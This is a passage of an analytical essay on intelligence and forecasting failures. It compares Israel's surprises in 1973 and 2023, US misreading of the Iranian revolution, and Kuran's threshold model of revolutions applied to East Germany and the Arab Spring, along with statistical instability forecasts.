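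The fact that Egypt did not attack in the spring was weaker support for the conception than it seemed. Egypt would have held back in May if it was waiting for bombers, but also if it had given up on them and was not yet ready for a smaller war.

### How a buildup became an exercise

The table sets the main evidence of the last two weeks beside Israeli military intelligence's estimate at the time.

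| Date in 1973 | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
| 1 October | Egypt began a large exercise near the Suez Canal; a lieutenant in Southern Command wrote that it was preparing for war | An exercise like earlier ones |
| 3 October | The lieutenant wrote a second paper; both enemy armies kept growing | War unlikely |
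| Night of 4 to 5 October | The Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families home | No explanation, but no change |
| 5 October | Israeli officers studied new air photographs of the Egyptian buildup | "Low" or "lower than low" probability |
| 6 October, about 4:30 a.m. | Marwan had told the head of the Mossad in London that war would begin that day | War at 6 p.m. |

The Agranat Commission found that the enemy deployment was unprecedented in its size and in the way it faced the fronts. Analysts explained the Syrian and Egyptian deployments separately, so they did not have to explain why both armies had reached full strength in the same week. They thought the Syrians were preparing to defend themselves, which was plausible because Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian jets in September, and that the Egyptians were exercising. Each explanation made the other easier to believe, because the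 analysts assumed Syria would not attack without Egypt.

Egypt's exercise was poor evidence of peace. The Soviet Union, Egypt's patron, had used an exercise as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and many Israeli officers began to worry when they saw Egypt's (Wilson Quarterly, 2014). The lieutenant, Benjamin Siman-Tov, gave his two papers to his superior, but according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, complacency led officers to ignore such evidence. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes another intelligence officer whose superiors reprimanded him for warning that Syria would attack.

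The departure of the Soviet families should have counted for more than another division on the canal, because countries do not evacuate children when an ally is just holding manoeuvres. Zeira later testified that the departure had troubled him because he could not explain it, but he kept his estimate until Marwan's warning arrived the next night.

Israel could have prepared without abandoning the conception. On 5 October, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan put the army on high alert, but nobody called up the reserves, who made up most of its strength (Center for Israel Education, 2014). On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

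Elazar waited because Zeira had promised that military intelligence would always give enough notice to call up the reserves. The army had based its defence on that promise and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission found no grounds for the promise. The promise probably did as much harm as the conception, because an army prepared for a surprise attack could have survived a wrong estimate with far fewer losses.

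### A theory, an officer or a deception?

The Agranat Commission blamed the failed estimate on stubborn loyalty to the conception, Zeira's guarantee and the misreading of the final reports. It also criticised an arrangement that gave the cabinet only one agency's intelligence estimate. It recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. But it held that Dayan had behaved reasonably in following his generals' advice, and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the last morning.

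The difference in treatment was partly due to the commission's remit. The government had asked about the information and decisions of the days before the war, and the commission declined to judge ministers' responsibility to parliament. Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* shows that ministers argued over this gap. Meir resigned soon after the report, although the commission had cleared her.

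Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of the 1973 war, puts more weight on particular officers. In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), he and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argue that leading analysts had a strong "need for cognitive closure", meaning that they wanted a firm answer and disliked reopening it. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski suggest that these men settled on the accepted view that an attack was unlikely and stopped responding to evidence against it.

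The idea fits Zeira, whom the commission described as very sure of himself and too ready to act as final arbiter. But psychologists did not test him in September 1973, and anyone who judges him from his testimony already knows how the war began. The same firmness had looked like good judgement that May.

Bar-Joseph's evidence about Zeira's conduct is stronger. Israel had secret eavesdropping devices in Egypt, which officials called the "special means of collection". According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work, the Egyptians found one by accident a few months before the war. Israeli officials then restricted use of the others, and only Zeira could order them switched on. Worried officers begged him to give the order. Meir and Dayan believed the devices were already on and would alert them to any Arab move. Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) calls this misunderstanding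 the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise.

Meir and Dayan were reassured when the devices produced no warning, although this gave them no information about whether an attack was coming. The Agranat Commission criticised Zeira for not taking "additional measures" that might have produced important information. The devices were still secret when the Commission wrote, so this was probably a guarded reference to them.

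Some writers attribute the surprise of 1973 mainly to Egypt, whose secrecy was certainly good. At least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know on 4 October that war was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Intercepted conversations between men who believed they were on an exercise would have sounded like one.

Bregman claims that Marwan had become a double agent and that Sadat sent him to London to mislead the Mossad about the hour of the attack. This could explain why the Israelis expected war at 6 p.m. when it began at 2 p.m., an error that further disrupted the call-up, but not why a deceiver would reveal the day. Zeira, who has promoted the double-agent theory, has an obvious interest in it because it shifts blame to the Mossad. The head of the Mossad, who defended Marwan, had an interest in protecting his best spy's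 reputation.

Deception only partly explains the surprise. It did not hide the evacuation or the size of the buildup, and several officers recognised that the exercise was a cover, using the same evidence Zeira had. By that test, the main cause was a failure of theory. Bar-Joseph also blames a failure of judgement by the one man who could have obtained better evidence. Elazar's delay was a failure of response.

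Overconfidence about the fighting made it more tempting to discount the evidence, because leaders who expect to win easily have less reason to take precautions. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, questions the usual psychological explanation, but it says Meir expected Israel to block the invaders quickly and then take new ground. That expectation collapsed in less than a week.

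### The plan called "Jericho Wall"

Before October 2023, Israeli officers had a new fixed assumption that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm in Gaza for economic reasons, and that Gaza was a secondary threat. In February 2025, TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster unsympathetic to Israel, reported these findings of the army's inquiry, citing Israeli Army Radio.

In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a retired lieutenant colonel who ran the Lebanon branch of military intelligence's strategic analysis recalls that officers took Hamas's absence from fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad as proof that it was deterred. They also thought that permits for Gazans to work in Israel restrained Hamas. But Hamas would also have stayed out of small fights and welcomed the permits if it was saving its strength for a large attack. The writer is an interested party, having spent 18 years in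 the organisation he criticises, but he covered a different front and has little to gain from these details.

Hamas began to discuss a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel. Yahya Sinwar, who became its leader in Gaza in 2017, developed the plan to overrun the army's Gaza Division and take hostages. According to DW, the army's inquiry drew this history from captured documents and interrogations, and concluded that Israeli intelligence did not know Hamas had considered carrying out the plan in May 2021.

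Israel obtained a version of Hamas's attack plan and named it "Jericho Wall", the *New York Times* revealed in November 2023. The document, which ran to about 40 pages and had been in Israeli hands for more than a year, set out rocket fire, drones to knock out cameras and automatic guns along the fence, and a mass assault on towns and bases, but gave no date. Officers judged that the plan was an aspiration beyond Hamas's ability.

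The document told Israeli analysts what preparations to look for, but it did not by itself prove that an attack was coming, since armies and militias write many plans that they never carry out. In July 2023, according to the *Times*, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely followed the plan. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She answered that it was a plan to start a war, not just to raid a village. Young women soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported seeing training near the fence, and several have said that their superiors ignored them.

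The analyst had the same evidence as the colonel and came much closer to the truth, although she did not predict the date. She also gave a reason that anyone could check against the document. If the published exchange is complete, it is the clearest sign that the army had the evidence for a strategic warning but interpreted it using a wrong theory of Hamas.

### The night of 6 to 7 October

During the night before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed that men in Gaza had switched on dozens of phones with Israeli SIM cards, which would work inside Israel. There were other signs of unusual readiness. The army and Shin Bet, the internal security service, later said that Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking.

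That made the sign less alarming, but perhaps not by as much as officers thought. Ynet reports that Hamas had planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, but postponed the attack so that its elite force could prepare further. The chief of staff, General Herzi Halevi, was spending the night of that Passover at a base near Gaza, unaware of the plan. If any of the earlier activity was part of those preparations, the fact that no attack came the next morning did not show that the sign was worthless. The Israelis may have had the same difficulty in judging Marwan's warning of May 1973.

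Senior officers discussed the signs by telephone, and at 3 a.m. General Yaron Finkelman, who headed Southern Command, suggested that Hamas was either holding a drill or had raised its alert because it feared an Israeli strike. According to Ynet, he had concluded in a 2022 discussion of "Jericho Wall" that Hamas could achieve surprise only by leading Israel to mistake its attack preparations for one of these two things.

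The officers asked for more intelligence and put off further discussion until the morning. Shin Bet sent a small team south, but the army did not put the Gaza Division on full alert, partly because, according to press accounts, it did not want to reveal its sources. Nobody woke Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the rockets began at 6:29 a.m.

Even a late alert might have saved many lives. Soldiers at the Paga outpost near Kibbutz Be'eri had carried out their normal dawn readiness drill, but they had trained for disturbances at the fence, not a large raid. An army inquiry reported by Ynet in September 2026 found that the forces there should have been able to defeat the attackers. Eighteen soldiers died in fighting in the area. The finding concerns only one outpost and may have been influenced by hindsight.

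### What the army's inquiries found

According to the inquiries of February 2025, Hamas overran the Gaza Division for about six hours, and the army needed about ten to regain control of the area. The inquiries faulted the army for relying on its barrier while thinning out its troops, and for believing that an intelligence warning would come before any attack. *Bringing Politics Back In* argues that leaders can become so sure of their sensors that they forget an enemy may find a simple way round them. At Paga, Hamas struck the intelligence-gathering systems at the start of its attack.

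General Eyal Zamir, who succeeded Halevi in 2025, appointed a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to review the inquiries. The panel examined 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. In November 2025 it reported that army units had already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", as TRT World quotes it, and that the army had failed to raise its readiness despite the warning. The panel rejected a lack of information as the cause of the failure.

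Israel National News lists the panel's six causes, including a mistaken picture of Hamas, the failure to deal with "Jericho Wall", and poor decisions about forces on the night itself. The mistaken picture of Hamas was a failure of theory. The decisions that night involved both judgement and response, because the officers had grounds for at least a local alert, which would have required little effort. It is harder to say what the army should have done about "Jericho Wall" in 2022, since reinforcing the whole border against an undated plan would have meant taking troops from elsewhere.

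The panel's work has limits. It rated five of the earlier inquiries as failures, including the one on the night before the attack, so the official account of the most important night was among the weakest. Ynet reports that the panel found investigators who lacked expertise or had looked at too few hours. The army has published little of the report, and the panel gave its conclusions about personal responsibility orally, according to Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity*. Turgeman had himself headed Southern Command. Zamir dismissed several senior officers that month (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*), so the men giving evidence had careers and reputations at stake.

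Soon afterwards, Zamir appointed another panel to study the handling of Hamas's plans (Fabian, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*). Its head, the retired general Roni Numa, said in July 2026 that such plans had been at the army's doorstep for nearly a decade. *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) also reports that he was shocked some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and Gazan culture. Numa's longer timescale suggests that there were earlier versions of the plan than the one the *New York Times* described, which would make the theory failure worse. His panel's full findings would show whether those versions existed.

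### 1973 and 2023 compared

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumption | Egypt would wait for air power, and Syria for Egypt | Hamas was deterred and wanted calm |
| Best evidence | Two massed armies, the Soviet evacuation and Marwan | The plan, the matching exercise and the signs of the last night |
| Harmless explanation | An exercise, and Syrian fear of Israel | An exercise, and Hamas's fear of Israel |
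| Earlier alarm | May 1973 | Earlier use of the SIM cards |
| Final warning | About nine and a half hours | None that led to a general alert |
| Assumed protection | Time to call up the reserves | The barrier and an expected warning |

The two failures were very similar, but *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) identifies an important difference. By the last day before the 1973 attack, Israeli leaders were urgently discussing a possible war, and its timing was the main surprise. In 2023 they were surprised by the attack itself, its scale and the enemy who carried it out. Milshtein is a former military intelligence officer who specialised in the Palestinians, so he too is writing about former colleagues.

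He quotes Bar-Joseph as saying that another difference is that in 1973 many people inside military intelligence saw the danger and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If that is right, dismissing one general might have prevented the first surprise but not the second. But the comparison may understate the dissent in 2023, because historians found many of the dissenters of 1973 in files that Israel declassified decades later, and the files on Hamas are still closed.

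The former Lebanon analyst argues that his predecessors in 1973 had a limited number of warning signs, while modern analysts receive so much material that a person with a fixed idea can always find support for it. The additional intelligence collected after 1973 did not correct the theory that analysts used to sort it.

### The safeguards that followed 1973

To end military intelligence's monopoly, the Agranat Commission recommended research departments in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry, an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, and a way to encourage criticism inside military intelligence. Military intelligence also set up a small review department known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly "on the contrary" in Aramaic. Its officers play devil's advocate against the prevailing estimate and can send their papers directly to the director of military intelligence and to political leaders,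 bypassing the heads of research.

Having separate agencies helps only if they make different mistakes. The former Lebanon analyst says that military intelligence, Shin Bet and the Mossad all misread Hamas before October 2023. He adds that a large network of specialists checked one another's work on Lebanon, while Israel relied on a small group to understand Gaza.

Israeli journalists have reported that the head of the devil's advocate department wrote papers in September 2023 questioning whether Hamas was really deterred. They do not suggest that he foresaw the invasion. If the reports are right, the department did its job by dissenting, but the army did not change its estimate or its deployment.

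Experiments on devil's advocacy have had mixed results, and a critic appointed to disagree may do so too routinely for the dissent to be informative. Suppose the department writes a dissent before every war, but also in nine quiet months out of ten. A dissenting paper then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, so it is barely evidence of war and a busy general can reasonably ignore it. To make its papers more useful, the department would have to state how strongly it disagrees each time and record how often it is right. The army has published no such record, so outsiders cannot tell how often the devil's advocates were right or how often anyone listened. The Unit 8200 analyst, by contrast, had not been assigned to disagree, and she pointed to a specific exercise that matched a specific plan.

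Israeli officers did study the failures of 1973. *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, a Times of Israel account from around the war's fortieth anniversary, reports that Aviv Kochavi, then director of military intelligence, warned of the danger of an organisation that is satisfied and lacks constant doubt. Kochavi was the army's chief of staff from 2019 until January 2023, and Israel obtained "Jericho Wall" during that time.

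Israel may also have drawn too specific a lesson from 1973. Afterwards, Israeli intelligence concentrated on signs that a neighbouring state was about to start a conventional war. In 2023 the security services warned Netanyahu several times of a growing risk of war, but they expected it to come from Iran or Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon.

### The missing state commission

Israel still had no state commission of inquiry into the 7 October attack as of 4 December 2026, more than three years later. In 1973 the government created the Agranat Commission about six weeks after the war began, and the commission published its first report the following April.

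The delay of an October 7 inquiry matters because the army's own inquiries did not examine political leaders. Nobody with full legal powers has established what Netanyahu and his predecessors knew about Hamas, or how far their policy of buying calm in Gaza shaped the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *The Israeli delay of an Oct. 7 inquiry serves to postpone responsibility* reports that the High Court has restricted the state comptroller, Israel's public auditor, from investigating several of the central questions. Rumours have spread in the absence of answers. Hazut (2026), in *Not Betrayal*, cites a poll in which about 40% of Israelis believed some version of a theory that security officials knew of the attack and let it happen. He rejects the theory and blames failures that built up over years at every level.

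Netanyahu has repeatedly called for an investigation into the October 7 attack but has not set one up (Yonatan, 2026, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*). The president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of a state commission, and Netanyahu says the current president is hostile to him. He is also an interested party, since the last state commission held him personally responsible for a deadly crush at a religious festival in 2021.

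After the election of October 2026, parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November for a bill to create a five-member commission of inquiry. The commission would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and issue a provisional report within a year, according to Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*. The bill must pass three more votes. Gadi Eisenkot, whose bloc promised the inquiry, was the army's chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, so the commission would have to examine his decisions too. On 4 December Netanyahu said he would accept a state commission under a judge whom both sides agree on. The offer was part of his proposal for a unity government, according to The Times of Israel's *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry*.

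## Why did specialists miss the revolutions in Iran, Eastern Europe and the Arab world?

Specialists on Iran, Eastern Europe and the Arab world had less evidence to work with than the Israeli generals did. Israel had obtained a copy of the attack plan "Jericho Wall", but revolutions rarely have a plan that a spy can steal. Whether a protest becomes a revolution depends on how millions of people react to one another, and most of them do not know beforehand what they will do. The specialists also held theories that made them slow to look for more evidence.

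### Iran in 1978

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had ruled since 1941 and had a large army and strong American backing. In January 1978 police in the city of Qom fired into a crowd protesting against a newspaper article that attacked Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric whom the Shah had exiled. Mourners gathered forty days later, riots followed, and the cycle repeated into the spring. After a lull in June the protests returned. Troops killed many demonstrators in Tehran on 8 September, and in October strikes spread to the oilfields. The Shah left in January 1979 and Khomeini took power on 11 February.

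In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation" (quoted by Lim in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*). A defence intelligence appraisal by Major Don Adamick, apparently from the same month, also expected the government to cope. At the end of October, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser was still asking the CIA who the Shah's opponents were, according to MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took for the US Intelligence*. On 11 November Carter wrote to his senior advisers to complain about the quality of political intelligence. *Policy Perception and Misperception* points out that his letter implied that intelligence, not policy, was at fault.

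The head of the CIA's analysis branch asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on misperception, to find out what had gone wrong in its analysis of Iran. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) compared the reports that reached the analysts between mid-1977 and 7 November 1978 with what the analysts wrote. Jervis, who did most of the work, added later reflections in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010).

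Few US intelligence analysts worked on Iran. The CIA had two political analysts and two economic analysts, and the two pairs seldom talked to each other, although inflation and unemployment were contributing to the unrest. Neither the State Department's intelligence bureau nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had an expert on Iranian politics.

These analysts knew little about anyone outside the elite. Almost no Americans in Iran spoke good Farsi, and most of the Shah's opponents they met were secular and middle-class. Khomeini's recorded sermons circulated freely, but the analysts received only one tape, even though the lead analyst had told the CIA's station in Tehran where in the bazaar to look. Devlin and Jervis write that, in retrospect, millions of Iranians clearly hated the Shah, but the word "hate" appeared in the official documents only once, in a report about one ayatollah's feelings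 towards another.

*Crisis and Intelligence*, a CIA-published article by Kitchens based on a 1984 talk, gives a more favourable account from a senior embassy official. The official maintained that by September 1978 American officers who spoke Farsi knew at least one leader in every dissident group except the communists. But he conceded that embassy officers had not met any religious leaders before March of that year. Knowing the leaders would not have been enough anyway, because they too could only guess how many people would follow them.

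Officials lacked evidence partly because they thought Iran was stable. They gave its domestic politics a low priority, and so collected too little information to make them doubt that view. When contrary evidence did arrive, they often gave it little weight. The February riots in Tabriz alarmed the American consul there, but the embassy disagreed, arguing that the government had not yet used all its means of control. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, describes an embassy telegram that called Khomeini the movement's "symbolic leader" and explained how deeply Islam mattered to most Iranians. He thinks such reports may never have reached the top of the government, partly because diplomats sent many of them in low-priority forms.

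### A belief that events could not disprove in time

The analysts expected the Shah to use as much force as he needed if the unrest became serious. This was sensible, because he had crushed protests in 1963 and, as they correctly judged, his army was still loyal. But they wrongly inferred from his restraint that the unrest was not yet serious.

| | The Shah would use full force if threatened | He would not |
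|---|---|---|
| **Unrest is mild** | No crackdown | No crackdown |
| **Unrest is serious** | Crackdown | No crackdown |

The absence of a crackdown rules out only one of these four possibilities. But the analysts had already ruled out the whole right-hand column, so they took the Shah's restraint to mean that the unrest was mild, and the longer he held back, the safer they thought he was.

While the unrest really was mild, the Shah was unlikely to order a crackdown, whatever his character, so analysts could learn almost nothing about him from a week without one (the likelihood ratio was about 1). His restraint became evidence of his character only when the danger was too obvious to deny. By mid-October some analysts doubted that force would still work, because soldiers could not make strikers produce oil, even if they could disperse a crowd.

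The analysts also took comfort in believing that the opposition would split, but this belief had the same defect. However long the Shah's opponents stayed united, they might still fall out the next week. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile, because a crackdown would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for a split gave the protests time to grow.

Devlin and Jervis argue that the analysts should have told their readers that any evidence disproving their belief would come too late, and lowered their confidence accordingly. They could also have tested the belief indirectly. The Shah had swung between repression and concession all year, and his generals had to persuade him to declare martial law in September. He had fled the country during a crisis in 1953. American diplomats were urging him to avoid force, which made a crackdown less likely, but the analysts told Jervis they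 had never noticed that this advice conflicted with their own forecast. Convention discouraged them from commenting on American policy. The Shah's lymphatic cancer, which may help explain his indecision, was secret.

The slow pace of events in Iran made it easier for analysts to keep their old estimate. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke the following summer. The strength of the protests would have astonished him and probably led him to question his assumptions. His colleagues, who read the same news a little at a time, adjusted to each piece of it.

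Some officials saw the danger sooner. Kitchens reports that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah's power rested on his army and security services, while the State Department's bureau gave more weight to popular support and the economy. Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk, gave British officials a gloomy forecast in October, but both they and his superiors thought he was wrong.

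Devlin and Jervis are cautious about treating this as proof that a better theory could have produced a better estimate from the same evidence. The pessimists had thought poorly of the Shah for years, and they suspect that many had wrongly predicted his fall before. The intelligence community had also made that mistake, giving him little chance of survival in its estimates of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Those false alarms made analysts reluctant to predict his fall again.

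In Iran, a mistaken theory kept specialists from filling gaps in their data. Correcting the theory might have led them to raise the alarm in September rather than November. A warning before September would have required knowing what ordinary Iranians would do once they saw others in the street. Jervis quotes Anthony Parsons, the British ambassador at the time, who said his embassy had known the regime was unpopular but had not foreseen that its separate opponents would combine.

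### Why people hide what they want

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) proposed a general explanation for such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. A small increase in the opposition's apparent size can then bring down a government that seemed unshakeable.

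His model starts with two preferences. A person's private preference is what he wants, and his public preference is what he says or shows he wants. He may lose his job or his freedom if he supports the opposition in public, but that risk falls as more people protest, because the police can't arrest everyone. Staying silent is uncomfortable, because he has to pretend. His threshold, *T*, is the share of the population that must already be protesting before this discomfort outweighs the risk. If *S* is the share already protesting, he joins when *S* ≥ *T*. His threshold falls if he comes to hate the government more or fear it less.

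In Kuran's example, each of ten people has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must be protesting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10% of the population is protesting. Everyone else has a threshold of at least 20%, so nobody else joins.

Now suppose that an unpleasant encounter with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. He joins the first, which brings the share protesting to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises the share to 30% and brings in the fourth. This continues until nine people are protesting. The tenth, whose threshold is 100%, stays at home.

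The table adds two variations.

| Thresholds (%) | Average | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, then 20 for all the others | 18 | 1 |

In the third row, the second person has the same bad day, but the third person is slightly more cautious, so the protest stops at two. The people in the last row are far readier to protest on average than those in the second row, yet only one of them does. An analyst with a perfect survey of average discontent would therefore expect the larger protest in the wrong society.

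Neither spies nor the participants can therefore see the data that decide the outcome. The first protester cannot tell which row he is in. The second does not know the third person's threshold and may not know his own, because people often don't know how much risk they will take until the moment comes. *Why Intelligence Fails* makes a similar point about Iran, where agents close to Khomeini could have reported what he intended but not how the public would respond, which Khomeini himself partly misjudged.

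### East Germany in 1989

Events in East Germany looked much like the second row of the table. In Leipzig, weekly demonstrations grew from a few thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October. The security forces held back that night, and well over 100,000 people marched the following Monday. With each march, people who had stayed at home learned that the crowd was larger, and the risk smaller, than they had thought. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

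A few months later, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes. Another 18% said they had expected it, but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

These people were recalling their expectations after the event, but hindsight bias would more likely have raised the 5% than lowered it. The question's wording could have lowered it, because someone who had expected a bloody uprising could honestly answer no when asked about a peaceful one. Even so, it is hard to believe that many East Germans saw the revolution coming and later forgot.

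People's later recollections of what they had wanted are less trustworthy. According to a summary of Kuran's article *Now out of never*, latecomers to a revolution portray themselves as long-standing opponents of the old regime. Hiding dislike of the government was safer before the revolution, and exaggerating it was advantageous afterwards. Interviews from 1990 therefore tend to overstate how much hidden opposition there had been, which makes them poor evidence for Kuran's theory. Anonymous surveys from before 1989 are better evidence. An East German youth research institute in Leipzig conducted some and found that young people's identification with the state fell steeply in the late 1980s, but the authorities kept the results secret.

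The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishments collapsed from within in 1989 and that, except in Poland, the organised opposition hardly mattered. He compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. A critic in The New York Review of Books considers this far too sweeping, and street protest did topple several of the regimes, as Hall (2000) notes in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*. But a bank run is also a threshold process, since each depositor withdraws his money because others are doing so. Kotkin's account and Kuran's therefore differ mainly over whether the process began within the establishment or among the public. The Soviet decision not to send troops also made protest less risky in every country at once, and a model of ten people in one country can include that decision only as an outside event.

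A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe thresholds directly, so a theorist can say afterwards that they were closely spaced if a revolution succeeded, or that there was a gap between them if it failed. Used like this, the model is as hard to disprove as the CIA's belief about the Shah. It becomes testable when researchers derive predictions from it, for example that people will criticise the government more in anonymous surveys than under their own names.

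### The Arab Spring

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread across the country, and President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled four weeks later. Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled Egypt for almost thirty years, resigned on 11 February 2011. Uprisings followed in Libya, Syria, Yemen and Bahrain.

The political scientist Gregory Gause admitted that the Arab uprisings had surprised him and nearly all his colleagues. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, an article on Middle East Forum, he wrote that specialists knew the Arab governments were deeply unpopular and in economic trouble. But these governments had survived for decades, and many scholars had set out to explain why.

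A blog post, *Did Middle East Studies Miss the Arab Spring?* (2011), lists three things that Gause thought specialists had underrated: relations between armies and rulers, the political effects of economic policy, and the strength of pan-Arab feeling. The first may have mattered most. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to save their presidents, while much of Syria's army fought for its president. The blogger agrees that few scholars had studied Arab armies since the coups of the 1950s and 1960s. Pan-Arab feeling helps explain why Egyptians saw a revolt in Tunisia as evidence about their own chances.

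Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab Uprisings* disputes that the field was at fault. It argues that protest, street politics and new media had been a major part of research on the region, and names several scholars whose work students could hardly have avoided. This is a fair answer to the charge of neglect, but it does not show that those scholars expected the uprisings, and Gause's main admission was that specialists had been surprised.

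Preference falsification only partly explains the surprise in the Arab cases, because dislike of the governments was no secret. Analysts didn't know how many people would act on it or whether soldiers would shoot. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) criticises commentators for moving too quickly from abstract threshold models to talk of a "Facebook revolution". It argues that a person's decision to protest probably depends more on people he knows than on strangers in a distant city. If so, two countries with identical thresholds for protest could behave differently because their social ties differ, and an analyst would also need hidden data on those ties.

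### Can vulnerability be ranked?

Kuran concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise people. The case for this is strong on timing, since nobody could have predicted Bouazizi's suicide from national statistics, and similar protests elsewhere had led to nothing. But forecasters who cannot say when a government will fall can still judge whether it is more likely to fall than others.

The best-known attempt at such a ranking came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the American government. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003. It claims more than 80% accuracy in distinguishing, two years ahead, countries heading for instability from those that would remain stable.

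The model used only four variables: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. It sorted regimes into five types, from full autocracy to full democracy. According to *A global model for forecasting political instability*, regime type was the strongest predictor, ahead of economic conditions, demography and geography. The type at highest risk of instability was a partial democracy split into hostile factions.

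When instability is rare, a model with 80% accuracy will be wrong about most of the countries it flags. Suppose that instability is about to break out in three of 160 countries, and that the model flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag about 34 countries, only two or three of them correctly. A flagged country then has about a 7% chance of instability, against about 0.5% for one it doesn't flag. That difference is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but a 7% chance is too low to justify predicting a revolution.

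The article's published data end in 2003, so it has no ranking for 2010, but the model would probably have done badly on Tunisia. The country was not a factional democracy, its infant mortality was low, and it has only two neighbours. Egypt may have looked somewhat riskier, though it was not a factional democracy either. The model also defined instability mainly as civil wars and reversals of democracy, which fits the wars in Libya and Syria much better than the fall of Ben Ali.

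Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later tested the model on different periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004, the years the original researchers had used to check it, and declined afterwards. The Arab uprisings do not account for the whole decline, according to PoliSciData's summary of the research, *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*. The causes of instability seem to change, so a ranking that was accurate for one decade can be wrong in the next.

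American analysts' assessment of Iran in 1975 is an example of a ranking made by judgement instead of statistics. Kitchens writes that, while preparing an estimate, they concluded that the Shah's regime was rigid and fragile. It had no independent institutions to support it and no reliable procedure for succession, so a shock or sustained pressure would probably bring it down. None of the analysts could claim to have foreseen what happened next, because they did not know how widely and deeply Iranians opposed the Shah. But they had identified the regime's vulnerability three years before the CIA's August 1978 judgement.

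The record therefore supports a weaker version of Kuran's claim. Specialists can sometimes tell which governments are brittle, though their rankings miss cases and produce false alarms, such as the early predictions of the Shah's fall. They cannot expect to know which protest will set off the cascade. Jervis adds that rulers who saw a revolution coming would flee, make concessions or use force, so a forecast they believed might prevent the revolution.

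A warning that the Shah's government in Iran was vulnerable could still have been useful. It would have given US officials reason to find out what people were hearing in the mosques, and to ask early what the United States would do if the Shah refused to use his army. Jervis thinks that by November 1978, when officials in Washington became alarmed, they had almost no effective options left.

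## Who foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union, and on what grounds?

American analysts had called the Shah's regime fragile three years before it fell, and they described Soviet weaknesses even longer before the Soviet Union collapsed. By the late 1970s the CIA was telling Congress that the Soviet economy was in lasting trouble. Even so, the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 surprised most governments and scholars.

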